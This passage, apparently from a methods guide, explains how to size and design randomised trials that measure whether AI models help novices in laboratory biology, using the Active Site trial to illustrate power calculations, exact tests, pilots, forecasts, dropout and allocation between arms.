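### How the base rate drives the answer

The researchers expected nearly one in five control participants to finish, but only about one in fifteen did. A lower base rate makes an effect of a given ratio harder to detect, but makes an effect of a given number of percentage points easier to detect.

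| Base rate | People per arm to detect a doubling | People per arm to detect a rise of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 474 | 153 |
| 10% | 217 | 217 |
| 20% | 89 | 320 |
| 40% | 24 | 423 |

A fixed ratio is hardest to detect near zero. When p is small, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is close to p itself. If the model doubles the rate, the variances in the two arms add up to about 3p while the gap between them is only p, so

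n per arm ≈ 8.56 × 3p / p² ≈ 26 / p

where 8.56 is (z_alpha + z_beta)². In other words, the required number of *successes* hardly changes. For base rates of 10% or less, detecting a doubling takes a trial large enough to expect roughly 22 to 25 successes in the control arm, however many people that means. The Active Site trial had five. At a base rate of 1%, it would take about 2,500 people per arm.

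A difference of a given number of percentage points is hardest to detect when the success rates are near 50%, because chance variation in a yes-or-no outcome is greatest there. The required sample shrinks again as the rates rise further above 50%, and a rise from 80% to 90% needs the same 217 people per arm as a rise from 10% to 20%.

With 90% power, detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate observed in the Active Site trial takes about 349 people per arm, and detecting a tripling takes about 111. The trial was therefore too small to detect even a tripling at that power.

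Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the trial was better at detecting differences on individual tasks and steps because success rates there were closer to 50%. That is correct for differences measured as ratios, but differences in percentage points are harder to detect near 50%. In cell culture, the observed rates of 55.3% and 68.8% differ by 13.5 points, and detecting a true difference of that size takes about 220 people per arm, nearly three times as many as the trial had. Detecting the same 13.5-point increase in end-to-end success, from 6.6% to 20.1%, would take only about 107 people per arm.

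However, a model that helps with cell culture may add fewer percentage points to the success rate on a task that almost nobody finishes. If it multiplied the end-to-end rate by the same factor as in cell culture (1.246), the rate would rise from 6.6% to only 8.2%, and detecting that increase would take about 4,500 people per arm. If it multiplied the *odds* of success by the same factor as in cell culture (1.79), the rate would rise to 11.2%, and detecting that increase would take about 650 people per arm.

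Planning for "the same effect as in cell culture" can therefore require 107, 650 or 4,500 people per arm. Readers cannot check the sample size if a plan gives only a ratio or only a difference. For this reason, Hickey and colleagues recommend reporting the expected result in each group, along with every other assumption in the calculation. Hong and colleagues did this, so readers can see which of their assumptions failed.

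Detecting a doubling from 6.6% takes almost 700 people in total, more than four and a half times as many as took part in the Active Site trial. In his post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti puts the cost of that trial at $1.9 million and says it took a team of four more than a year. He adds that most of the costs are fixed, but his example is giving another model to participants who have already been recruited. Adding participants is more expensive, because each one in the Active Site trial received hourly pay and could spend up to 156 hours in a supervised laboratory, and staff had to assess every sample they submitted. The costs of design, piloting and ethics approval would not grow in proportion, so a trial with 700 people might cost less than four and a half times as much, but it would still need far more laboratory space and staff time.

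### Why the z-test fails when successes are rare

The sample-size formula and the z-test both assume that the estimated difference follows a normal distribution, the bell curve from which z_alpha and z_beta come. This is a good approximation when each arm has dozens of successes and failures, but not when one arm has four successes and the other has five. With so few successes, the counts can take only a few plausible values, the distribution of each count is lopsided because it can't go below zero, and the standard error depends on the same few successes as the estimate.

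Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting possible assignments. In the Active Site trial, nine of 153 people succeeded end to end. If the models made no difference, the same nine people would have succeeded in either arm, and only the random assignment determined how many of them were among the 77 with AI. The AI arm gets at least four of the nine in 75.9% of all possible assignments, so the trial's P value is 0.759.

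Suppose the AI arm had instead produced seven of the nine successes. The pooled z-test gives a one-sided P value of 0.045, so researchers would declare uplift. But seven or more of the nine would fall in the AI arm by chance in 8.6% of assignments, so the z-test understates the P value by almost half. Even three successes against none are significant under the z-test, although all three would fall in the AI arm by chance one time in eight.

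Across many trials, the error is smaller. If the arms have 77 and 76 people and the true success rate is 6% in both, the pooled z-test gives a false positive for uplift about 6% of the time, slightly above the intended 5%. Fisher's test does so only about 2% of the time. These rates can be calculated by going through all 6,006 possible pairs of success counts and adding up the probabilities of those that would give a positive result in each test.

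That caution has a price. With nine successes in total, the AI arm needs eight of them to pass Fisher's test, because seven gives 0.086 and eight gives 0.018, with nothing in between. The test gives up power because it can't use the rest of its 5% allowance. A common correction to the sample size allows for this:

n for Fisher's test ≈ (n/4) × [1 + √(1 + 4 / (n × gap))]²

where n is the number per arm from the z-test formula and the gap is p_A − p_C. It raises the 75 per arm in Active Site's plan to about 84, and the 349 needed to detect a doubling from 6.6% to about 379.

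Hong and colleagues registered a one-sided z-test before the trial. Too few people succeeded for that test to be appropriate, so they replaced it with a one-sided Fisher's exact test in the statistical analysis plan. They finalised the plan before unblinding, when analysts learn who was in which arm. The total number of successes doesn't show which arm is ahead, so using it to choose a test doesn't favour either arm.

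Switching from the z-test to Fisher's test did not change the conclusion for the primary outcome, for which the z-test would have given a P value of 0.64. But the team also used Fisher's test for the individual tasks, and this changed the result for cell culture. In that task, 53 of 77 people in the AI arm and 42 of 76 in the control arm succeeded, and these counts are large enough for a z-test. The pooled z-test gives a one-sided P value of 0.042 and Fisher's test gives 0.059, so cell culture would have counted as significant at the 5% level under the originally registered test.

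With either test, there is moderate evidence that the models helped with cell culture, and which side of 0.05 the P value falls on matters little. Even a P value of 0.042 would not establish a benefit, because cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes and the team did not correct for testing several.

Researchers who expect few successes can get more power from Barnard's test or Boschloo's test than from Fisher's. Fisher's test compares the observed result only with results that have the same total number of successes, which is why its P values jump. The other two tests include every possible total, so their false-positive rates can come closer to the full 5% without exceeding it. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019), a review of these methods, reports a comparison by Martín Andrés and Silva Mato in which a version of Barnard's test had the most power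 on average. Boschloo's test, which ranks possible results by their Fisher P values, was among the next best. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake, also cited in the review, recommend Boschloo's test or a similar one.

The mid-P version of Fisher's test is a simpler compromise. It counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. For seven successes against two, this gives a p-value of 0.052 instead of 0.086. The review describes it as a good approximation to Boschloo's test, but it doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate below 5%. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) classes it as non-exact and notes that such tests are hard to compare fairly with exact ones, because the acceptable amount of excess error is a matter of judgement. For a trial whose result may affect a model's release,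 a guaranteed error rate is worth having, and Boschloo's test provides one with less loss of power than Fisher's. The team should name Boschloo's test in the registration from the start.

### Computing power by simulation

For one yes-or-no outcome in two arms, researchers can calculate power exactly by going through every possible pair of success counts. Many uplift trials are more complicated. No standard formula covers the combination of features in the Active Site trial, where each person attempted several tasks, people who succeeded at one tended to succeed at others, and nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture.

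Researchers can estimate the power of a given sample size by simulation. They generate many trials on a computer, with the effect they hope to detect built in, and count how many produce a significant result. *Simulation methods to estimate design power* (Arnold, Hogan and colleagues, 2011) sets out the procedure for studies in which people belong to groups, such as children in villages. In an uplift trial with several tasks, each participant can be treated as a group and their task results as its members.

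1. Choose the assumptions: the success rate on each task without the model, the effect of the model on each task, and how much participants differ in ability. These should come from a pilot or an earlier trial where possible.
2. Create the planned number of imaginary participants and assign them to arms by the method the trial will use.
3. Draw an ability for each participant at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. The wider the distribution, the more closely one person's results on different tasks go together.
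4. Calculate each participant's chance of success on each task from

   log odds of success = baseline for the task + effect of the model (AI arm only) + ability

   and draw a success or a failure with that probability.
5. Apply the rules of the trial. Anyone who failed cell culture can't succeed at virus production, for example, and anyone who drops out counts as not having finished.
6. Run the planned analysis on the imaginary data, with the exact test the team will use, and record whether the result is significant.
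7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 at least 1,000 times.
8. Divide the number of significant results by the number of repetitions. That fraction is the power. If it is too low, increase the number of participants and start again.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point. With 10,000, it is 0.3 points, which is more than precise enough given how uncertain the assumptions usually are.

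Arnold and colleagues strongly recommend checking for programming errors by rerunning the simulation with the model's effect set to zero. Every significant result is then a false positive, so at an alpha of 0.05 about 5% of the repetitions should be significant. A figure of 15% would suggest a mistake in the code or an analysis that ignores the correlation between results from the same person. With Fisher's test and few successes, however, the figure can correctly fall to around 2%, as it does for arms the size of Active Site's. To distinguish this from a bug, researchers can repeat the check with a base rate near 50% and several hundred people per arm, where the figure should be much closer to 5%.

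Simulation also lets the team compare choices that the formula can't, such as whether to lengthen the trial or let everyone attempt virus production with cells supplied by staff. The team has to guess how each change would affect the success rates. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, a tutorial on the method, stresses that the estimated power is accurate only if the simulated data resemble the real experiment. Hong and colleagues took the success rates they used for planning from simulations of the three tasks, and more repetitions would not have revealed that the rate assumed for cloning was three times too high.

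## Allowing for wrong assumptions and dropout

Before a trial begins, nobody knows the base rate or the model's effect. The team has to estimate the base rate, but it can choose the effect to put in the formula, which should be the smallest uplift that would change a decision. A forecast of the true effect is still useful for judging how likely the trial is to detect an effect.

### Pilots

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends piloting the full protocol on people outside the main study, partly to find tasks that almost nobody or almost everybody can do.

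Even a small pilot can expose a large error in an assumed success rate. The Active Site plan assumed that 58.5% of controls would complete molecular cloning, but 18.4% did. If ten novices had first attempted the task under trial conditions, the chance of three or fewer succeeding would have been 91% at a true rate of 18.4%, and 7% at 58.5%. This check works only if the pilot uses real novices and gives them the full time. The pilot tests for the Active Site trial gave results that were too optimistic, and Hong and colleagues conclude that larger pilots may be needed to estimate base rates realistically.

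A ten-person pilot is far too small to estimate the rate of end-to-end success. If the true rate were the 6.6% observed in the trial, the pilot would have no successes about half the time. If it were the 18.8% assumed in planning, this would still happen 12% of the time, so a pilot with no successes could not rule out that rate.

A base rate estimated from a pilot should also have a confidence interval. If 4 of 20 people succeed without the model, the estimated base rate is 20%, and detecting a doubling takes 89 people per arm. But the exact 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%, and across that range the required number falls from about 411 per arm to 19. To detect a given ratio, a team should plan for a base rate near the bottom of the interval. If the target is a difference in percentage points, the team should plan for success rates as close to 50% as the interval allows, because chance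 variation is greatest there.

The effect seen in a pilot is an even worse guide. Suppose a pilot has five people per arm, and one person succeeds without the model while three succeed with it. A trial planned on those rates, 20% and 60%, would need 24 people per arm. One more success in the control arm would raise that number to 106.

### Earlier trials

A finished trial with similar people, tasks and time limits is a better source for the baseline success rate. Luca Righetti writes in his post for METR that novices' ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement, and that the Active Site trial established a baseline for it. That baseline is still rough. Five of the 76 controls succeeded, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 14.7%, so a trial could need anywhere from about 135 to 1,130 people per arm to detect a doubling of the success rate.

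Comparable trials are also scarce, and Paskov and colleagues report that published uplift studies often omit key details of their methods for safety reasons.

Assuming an effect size from a different kind of task can make a trial too small. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate on biology questions at a computer. Treating that figure as an odds ratio and applying it to a base rate of 6.6% gives a success rate of 22.7%, and a laboratory trial planned to detect that rise would need only 81 people per arm. Active Site's trial was almost that large, and its AI arm did slightly worse than its controls.

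Published effects also tend to be too large. A small trial reaches significance only when its estimate is big, so chance has exaggerated most of the significant results from small trials, a bias called the winner's curse. In the invented trial with ten people per arm, if three people in the control arm succeeded, nine in the AI arm had to succeed to reach significance, a gap of 60 percentage points when the true effect was 30. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that effects in replications of social and behavioural research are typically less than half the original size. For an outcome measured on a scale, halving the effect quadruples the required sample size.

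### Expert forecasts

Forecasts are cheaper than a pilot. For the Active Site trial, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports median forecasts of 12% end-to-end success for the control arm and 27% for the AI arm. The table shows what a planner would have concluded from these forecasts and from each group's.

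| Forecasters | Control arm | AI arm | People per arm for 90% power | Power with 76 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12% | 27% | 118 | 76% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 281 | 45% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 388 | 36% |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | 89 | 86% |
| Observed result | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

The forecasts came too late to influence the design, because Active Site approached the institute only in August 2025, when the trial was nearly over. The overall medians would have implied a larger trial than the team's own figures did, but still one too small to detect a doubling from the true base rate.

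The medians for the whole group are 15 points apart, whereas the superforecasters' are 8 points apart and the virologists' are 10. This can happen because the institute took the median for each arm separately, so the two medians may come from different forecasters. A team using forecasts for planning should keep each person's two answers together and calculate a sample size for each pair.

The superforecasters came closest on both arms and the virologists were furthest off. With so few people in each group, this ranking is uncertain, but it fits a larger body of evidence. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated effects. Expertise in the field did not make them more accurate, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. The average forecast still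 predicted well which effects would be larger, so it makes sense to correct forecasts instead of ignoring them.

DellaVigna and Vivalt propose shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters. If a planner kept the 12% base rate but halved the forecast gain from 15 points to 7.5, the trial would need 403 people per arm instead of 118. Shrinking the forecast gain does not correct an overestimated base rate, which needs a separate adjustment.

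The way a team asks for forecasts also matters a little. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) found that the format mostly made little difference to people's answers, but they gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range.

After learning the result, the institute's forecasters expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the control arm's success rate stayed at 6.6%, detecting a rise to 11% would take about 709 people per arm. These forecasts may be too low, since the forecasters had just been surprised by a null result, and Parry and colleagues note that benchmark performance has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. A team that cares about a 10-point uplift should size its trial to detect 10 points, regardless of these forecasts.

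### Averaging power over several scenarios

Instead of choosing one set of assumptions, a team can write down several plausible ones, give each a weight, and average the power across them. The average is called the assurance:

assurance = Σ (weight of the scenario × power if the scenario is true)

The weights must add up to 1. Unlike power, assurance takes into account that the assumptions may be wrong.

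This example uses three equally weighted scenarios: the rates in the Active Site plan (18.8% and 40.4%), the forecast rates (12% and 27%), and a doubling of the observed base rate (6.6% and 13.2%).

| People per arm | Power, plan | Power, forecast | Power, doubling from 6.6% | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 90% | 76% | 39% | 68% |
| 118 | 98% | 90% | 52% | 80% |
| 200 | over 99% | 99% | 72% | 90% |

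A trial that had 90% power under its planning assumptions had an assurance of 68%. Raising the assurance to 90% takes about 200 people per arm, more than two and a half times the original number. The team could not have known the 6.6% figure in advance, but the superforecasters' figures of 8% and 16% describe nearly the same scenario.

Assurance averages power across scenarios, so it can hide low power in one of them. With 200 people per arm, the trial would still miss a doubling from 6.6% more than a quarter of the time. If that scenario worries the developer most, the team should size the trial for it and treat the assurance as a secondary check.

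Assurance also has an upper limit when one of the scenarios is that the model has no effect. If that scenario has a weight of one quarter, assurance cannot exceed about 76%, however many people take part, because a trial should rarely find uplift that doesn't exist. Low assurance may therefore mean that the model probably doesn't help much, which is not a reason to recruit more people.

### Dropout

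The usual correction for dropout is to divide the sample size by the share of people expected to stay. If 16% leave, 75 people per arm becomes 75 / 0.84, rounded up to 90. This is correct only if the analysis excludes the people who leave and their outcomes are missing at random. Here, missing at random means that people who leave would have succeeded as often as similar people in the same arm who stayed.

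An intention-to-treat analysis keeps dropouts in the sample and usually counts them as failures, which lowers the success rate in both arms and shrinks the effect. If the planned rates describe only people who stay, 16% dropout lowers the control arm's rate from 18.8% to 15.8% and the AI arm's from 40.4% to 33.9%. The gap falls from 21.6 to 18.1 percentage points, and the formula then gives 96 people per arm.

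How much the two corrections differ depends on how common success is:

| Success rates among people who stay | No dropout | 16% drop out and are excluded | 16% drop out and count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% | 75 | 90 | 96 |
| 62.5% and 79.7% | 118 | 141 | 196 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 349 | 416 | 423 |

The middle row uses the cell-culture rates of Active Site participants who attended enough sessions. Lower success rates also reduce chance variation when success is rare, which offsets much of the power lost to the smaller gap between the arms. When success is common, the variation hardly falls or even rises, so the usual correction leaves the trial well short of the participants it needs.

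Hong and colleagues aimed for 160 participants when the calculation called for 150, which allowed for losing about 6%. Of the 153 who took part, 25 (16%) left early or missed too many sessions. With 76 people per arm and the planned success rates, this alone would have cut the power from 90% to about 83%. People who leave may still have succeeded, though, and the success counts for the full group and for those who attended enough sessions imply that four of the 25 had passed cell culture, two in each arm.

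A base rate from an earlier intention-to-treat analysis already reflects dropout, so a planner should not adjust it for dropout again. The 6.6% from the Active Site trial, for example, includes people who left, so a repeat with similar dropout could use it unchanged.

People may also drop out of the arms at different rates. If access to a model keeps novices from giving up, an intention-to-treat analysis rightly counts that as part of the effect of access, while an analysis that excludes dropouts would miss it. Active Site's dropout was well balanced, with 13 people lost from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking dropout by arm during the trial, with thresholds set in advance for pausing or stopping. Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it. Hong and colleagues, for example, paid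 a bonus for completing the protocol on top of an hourly wage.

### Correcting the sample size without unblinding

When participants join over time, the team can check the assumed base rate partway through and recruit more people if it was wrong. In blinded sample-size re-estimation, the team counts successes across both arms together, so nobody learns which arm is ahead.

1. Before the trial, fix the effect worth detecting, such as a doubling, along with the date of the check and the largest sample the team can afford.
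2. At the check, divide all successes so far by all participants whose outcomes are known. This is the pooled success rate, p̄.
3. Split the pooled rate into the two rates that the chosen effect implies. For a risk ratio R and equal arms, the control rate is 2p̄ / (1 + R) and the AI rate is R times that.
4. Put these rates into the sample-size formula and recruit up to the new total or the maximum, whichever is smaller.

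The Active Site plan implied a pooled success rate of 29.6%, but the observed rate was 5.9% (9 of 153). If AI access doubles the success rate, a pooled rate of 5.9% means 3.9% in the control arm and 7.8% in the AI arm, and the formula gives about 615 people per arm. The pooled rate also shows that the plan had failed, because the gap between the arms could be at most about 12 points, even if every success were in the AI arm, and the plan had assumed nearly 22.

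The check has little effect on the false-positive rate, because the total number of successes gives very little information about how they are divided between the arms. But the estimate is rough: nine successes in 153 people are compatible with a true pooled rate from about 3% to 11%. The new figure may also exceed the team's resources, so the team should decide beforehand what it will do in that case, such as switching the remaining resources to a different trial with easier tasks.

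### Looking at the arms before the end

A group-sequential trial compares the arms at planned points and stops early if the evidence is strong enough. Someone outside the team should make these comparisons so that the staff stay blinded. At Active Site, the independent statistician who ran the randomisation could have made them.

Each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. Testing at a one-sided 5% both halfway and at the end gives a false-positive rate of about 8%. Alpha spending prevents this by dividing the 5% between the looks according to a schedule fixed in advance. An O'Brien–Fleming schedule allots very little of it to the early look, so the P value has to be below about 0.006 halfway and about 0.048 at the end. A Pocock schedule uses the same cut-off, about 0.030, at both looks.

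Spending alpha early makes the final test stricter, so keeping 90% power requires a larger maximum sample. With two looks, a trial that needed 75 people per arm would need 76 with O'Brien–Fleming, an increase of under 1%, or about 83 with Pocock, an increase of about 10%. But if the planned effect is real, the trial stops halfway about 32% of the time with O'Brien–Fleming and 62% with Pocock.

These figures rely on the normal approximation, and early looks at the data are nearly useless when success is rare. For example, with 38 people per arm, even seven successes against none give a one-sided P value of 0.0058 in Fisher's test, slightly too high to meet the O'Brien–Fleming cut-off.

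A trial that stops early because the AI arm is far ahead tends to exaggerate the effect, for the same reason that small trials with significant results do. Some designs also allow stopping for futility, when the trial is unlikely to find uplift. This saves money but leaves a wide confidence interval, so it suits a productivity trial better than a safety trial meant to rule out uplift.

### One batch or several cohorts

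Neither method could have enlarged the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues randomised all 153 people in a single batch, and everyone worked over the same eight weeks. By the time enough people had finished to give a useful estimate of the pooled rate, recruitment was long over. An interim comparison could only have ended the trial sooner.

The team could still make smaller changes. On the second day, after few people had passed the pipetting warm-up, it let people move on to the next tasks if they met a lower standard. This kept people in the trial but couldn't add successes at the end of the sequence.

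The team could also enrol people in successive cohorts, randomising each cohort separately with half in each arm, and use the first cohort's success rate, pooled across both arms, to decide how many more people to enrol. The first cohort would then serve as a pilot, but the team should include its data in the main analysis only if the tasks stay the same.

Cohorts also make a large trial possible in a small laboratory. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% takes about 700 people, or five cohorts the size of Active Site's. At eight weeks per cohort, the trial would last 40 weeks even without breaks. The 615 per arm based on the pooled rate would take about eight cohorts and well over a year. Over that time, staff may change, early participants may talk to later ones, and later cohorts will probably use newer models. The analysis should therefore compare people only with others in their own cohort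 and then combine those comparisons.

Righetti suggests a "continuous" trial, which recruits new participants as new models come out, for when decision-makers need constant evidence. Each cohort would then improve the estimate of the base rate, as long as it included its own controls and the tasks stayed the same.

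## Dividing participants between the arms

All the sample sizes so far are for trials with two equal arms. A team with 240 novices could instead put 160 in the AI arm, or divide them among several models. The split affects how precise each comparison is and which questions the team can answer.

### Why equal arms are the default

Suppose that N people take part, that a fraction f of them are in the AI arm, and that outcomes in both arms have a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the difference between the arms is then

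σ²/(fN) + σ²/((1 − f)N) = σ² / (N × f(1 − f))

Equal arms give the most precise estimate if outcomes vary equally in both arms and every participant costs the same, because f(1 − f) is largest when f, the share of participants in the AI arm, is one half. With r people in the AI arm for every control, f is r/(1 + r), and the trial needs (1 + r)²/(4r) times as many people as one with equal arms to be equally precise.

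| Split | Extra people needed | Power if the total stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | none | 90% |
| 1.5:1 | 4% | 89% |
| 2:1 | 12.5% | 87% |
| 3:1 | 33% | 81% |
| 4:1 | 56% | 76% |

A trial that needs 150 people in two equal arms needs 169 for the same power if they are split 2:1, and 200 if they are split 3:1. Small departures from an equal split barely increase the number of people needed, but the number rises quickly beyond 2:1.

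### When outcomes vary more in one arm

If outcomes in one arm are noisier, that arm should be larger. Moving one person from the control arm to the AI arm lowers the AI arm's share of the variance by about σ_A²/n_A² and raises the control arm's share by about σ_C²/n_C². The best split is the one where these two changes cancel, which gives

n_A / n_C = σ_A / σ_C

This is the Neyman allocation. For a yes-or-no outcome, each σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate in that arm. If the model triples the 6.6% success rate of the Active Site controls to 19.8%, σ is 0.248 in the control arm and 0.398 in the AI arm, so the best split is about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the AI arm. This split reduces the variance by only about 5% compared with an equal split.

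Even that small gain depends on the statistical test. Making the AI arm larger reduces the total needed to detect the tripling from about 217 people to 206 with an unpooled z-test, but increases it from about 222 to 236 with a pooled z-test. The total rises with the pooled test because the larger AI arm pulls the pooled success rate up towards 50%, where chance variation is greater. A team considering unequal arms should therefore calculate power with the test it plans to use.

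The arm that the Neyman allocation favours also depends on the success rates. It gives more people to the arm with the *lower* success rate when the two rates add up to more than 100%, as Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*. At the rates observed for cell culture, 55.3% and 68.8%, it favours the control arm by 1.07 to 1 and reduces the variance by about 0.1%.

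In practice, researchers have to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that the estimated Neyman split can be worse than equal arms. With a pilot of 20 people and normally distributed outcomes, it is worse whenever the true ratio of the standard deviations lies between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 people, the range is 0.81 to 1.23. At best, the estimated split halves the variance relative to equal arms, but the possible increase in variance has no upper limit.

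Low success rates make small pilots even less useful. If a pilot has ten people per arm and the true success rates are 6.6% and 19.8%, there is a 56% chance that at least one arm has no successes. That arm's estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula would put everyone in the other arm. Cai and Rafi use equal arms in that case. Averaged over all possible pilots, the 5% gain shrinks to less than 1%, which isn't worth pursuing in most uplift trials.

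### When people in one arm cost more

With a fixed budget, what matters is how much precision each dollar buys. If a participant costs c_A in the AI arm and c_C in the control arm, the same reasoning gives

n_A / n_C = (σ_A / σ_C) × √(c_C / c_A)

The best ratio of controls to AI participants rises only with the square root of their relative cost. If AI participants cost four times as much as controls and the standard deviations are equal, the best split is one AI participant to two controls. This split costs 10% less than equal arms for the same precision.

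In a laboratory trial, model use will rarely make one arm much more expensive than the other. Hong and colleagues report that the heaviest user in the Active Site trial used about 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) in eight weeks. Even at $100 per million tokens, that would cost $140, or less than a dollar for each hour in the laboratory. Cost could matter more in a short computer-based trial with an expensive model that works unattended for hours.

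### Practical reasons for unequal arms

Limited space can force an unequal split. At Active Site, the two arms worked in separate rooms, and the team randomised people separately within the morning and afternoon sessions so that everyone would have a workstation. Suppose the control room has only 40 places but the AI room has 80. Filling both rooms gives the same precision as two arms of 53 people, while leaving half the AI room empty gives only the precision of two arms of 40. Enlarging the AI arm further can't raise the precision above that of two arms of 80, because the variance from the 40 controls remains.

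A team may also want a larger AI arm to study how people use the model. This provides more of the rich description that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, while keeping the statistical test. With 240 people, a 2:1 split yields 160 sets of transcripts instead of 120, but the comparison is only as precise as one with 213 people in equal arms. If 2% of users show a behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once rises from 91% to 96%. The case for 2:1 is stronger when researchers need to compare common patterns of use than when they only want to spot rare ones.

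Some volunteers will refuse to join if they might end up without the model. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused randomisation, which protects the comparison but may remove the keenest users of AI. A 2:1 split in favour of the model gives volunteers a two-in-three chance of getting it. If this raises recruitment from 240 people to 270, the trial is as precise as one with 240 people in equal arms, and it may include more of these keen users. Another option is to keep the arms equal and promise controls access afterwards, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends on ethical grounds.

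### Several models and one control arm

Participants in the AI arm of the Active Site trial could use models from three companies and switch between them at will, so the trial can't show how much any one company's models helped. Measuring this would have required a separate arm for each company, though all these arms could have shared one control arm.

Suppose there are K AI arms with n people each and a control arm with m times as many. The total is N = n(K + m), and each comparison with the control arm has a variance of

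σ²/n + σ²/(mn) = (σ²/N) × (1 + K + m + K/m)

Only the last two terms depend on m. As m rises, the first grows and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest when m = √K. The control arm should therefore be √K times the size of each AI arm. It is larger because each control participant contributes to every comparison, while each AI participant contributes to only one. Statisticians usually credit this square-root rule to Charles Dunnett, who also devised the standard test for comparing several treatments with one control.

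With four AI arms and 240 people, the rule gives 80 controls and 40 people per model. Each comparison between a model and the controls then has a variance of σ² × (1/40 + 1/80) = 0.0375σ². Five equal arms of 48 would give 0.0417σ², so the rule reduces the variance by 10%. With two AI arms, the reduction is only 3%. Sharing one control group reduces the variance much more, since four separate trials of 60 people, each split evenly, would give 0.0667σ².

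The larger control arm makes comparisons between the models less precise. It leaves 40 people per model instead of 48, which raises the variance of those comparisons by 20%. A team that mainly wants to know which model helps most should keep the AI arms large and may not need a control arm.

### When to correct for several comparisons

Sharing controls also makes the results correlated. If the controls happen to do badly, every model looks more helpful than it is. With four models that give no uplift and a one-sided 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false positive (the familywise error rate) is about 16% under the square-root rule, compared with 19% for four separate trials.

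Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the decision the trial will inform. If a single significant result would lead to the claim that current models provide uplift, the team should correct, because four tests give that claim four chances to be wrong. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides alpha by the number of tests, which increases the required sample by about 45% for four tests. Dunnett's test accounts for the shared controls and increases the required sample by about 38% when the arms are equal in size.

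If four developers each use only the result for their own model, there is little reason to correct for multiple comparisons, since nobody would correct across four separate trials. Hong and colleagues applied similar reasoning to outcomes, making no correction across the individual laboratory tasks because each task reflects a distinct skill. In a misuse trial, a correction also makes the team more likely to miss a dangerous model.

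No correction for multiple testing is needed when the aim is to rule out uplift above a margin for *every* model before releasing any of them. If four models are each tested at the 5% level, one that exceeds the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, so the chance of wrongly clearing all four is also at most 5%. However, requiring every model to pass lowers power. If each test has a 90% chance of clearing a harmless model, the chance of clearing four harmless models is between 66% and 90%.

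### Choosing a design for 240 novices

Suppose a team has 240 novices, access to three models, and a task that 20% of people complete without AI. The team also wants to know whether training people to use the models would increase the uplift. The table shows the smallest effect that each of four designs could detect with 90% power and a one-sided 5% test.

| Design | People | Uplift it can detect | Effect of training it can detect |
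|---|---|---|---|
| One AI arm with all three models | 120 AI, 120 control | 17 points | none |
| One arm per model | 51 per model, 87 control | 24 points for each model | none |
| Two-by-two: model access crossed with training | 60 in each of four groups | 17 points, averaged over trained and untrained people | 33 points, as a difference in uplift |
| Control, AI without training, AI with training | 80 in each | 21 points for each AI arm | 23 points |

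A single AI arm with access to all the models is the best choice for a team that wants to know whether current AI helps novices at all. It also resembles real use, where people can switch models when one gives poor advice. However, a developer can't use this design to determine whether its own model is responsible for any uplift.

Giving each model its own arm raises the smallest detectable uplift from 17 points to 24, or to about 28 with a Bonferroni correction for three tests. If one model brings the success rate to 40%, another would have to bring it to about 68% for the trial to reliably detect a difference between them. The team can still combine the three AI arms and compare their 153 participants with the 87 controls, with only 8% more variance than in a comparison between two arms of 120. But this estimates the average uplift from being assigned one model, which may be smaller than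 the uplift from having all three.

The two-by-two design is a factorial design, meaning that it tests two factors at once by trying every combination. All 240 people contribute to both comparisons, the one between model and no model and the one between training and no training. This works well when each factor has about the same effect whether or not the other is present. For example, if both the model and an extra week in the laboratory help, one trial can measure both effects with the number of participants it would need to measure one.

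Training in the use of models is different because it should help only people who have a model. The team therefore wants to know the interaction between training and model access, which is how much the uplift changes with training.

### Why interactions need so many people

In a two-by-two trial, each of the four groups has N/4 people, so each group's average has a variance of 4σ²/N. The main effect of the model is the average of the two groups with it minus the average of the two groups without it:

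main effect = ½(AI trained + AI untrained) − ½(control trained + control untrained)

Each group has a weight of one half, which becomes one quarter when squared, so the variance is 4 × ¼ × 4σ²/N = 4σ²/N. The interaction is the uplift among trained people minus the uplift among untrained people:

interaction = (AI trained − control trained) − (AI untrained − control untrained)

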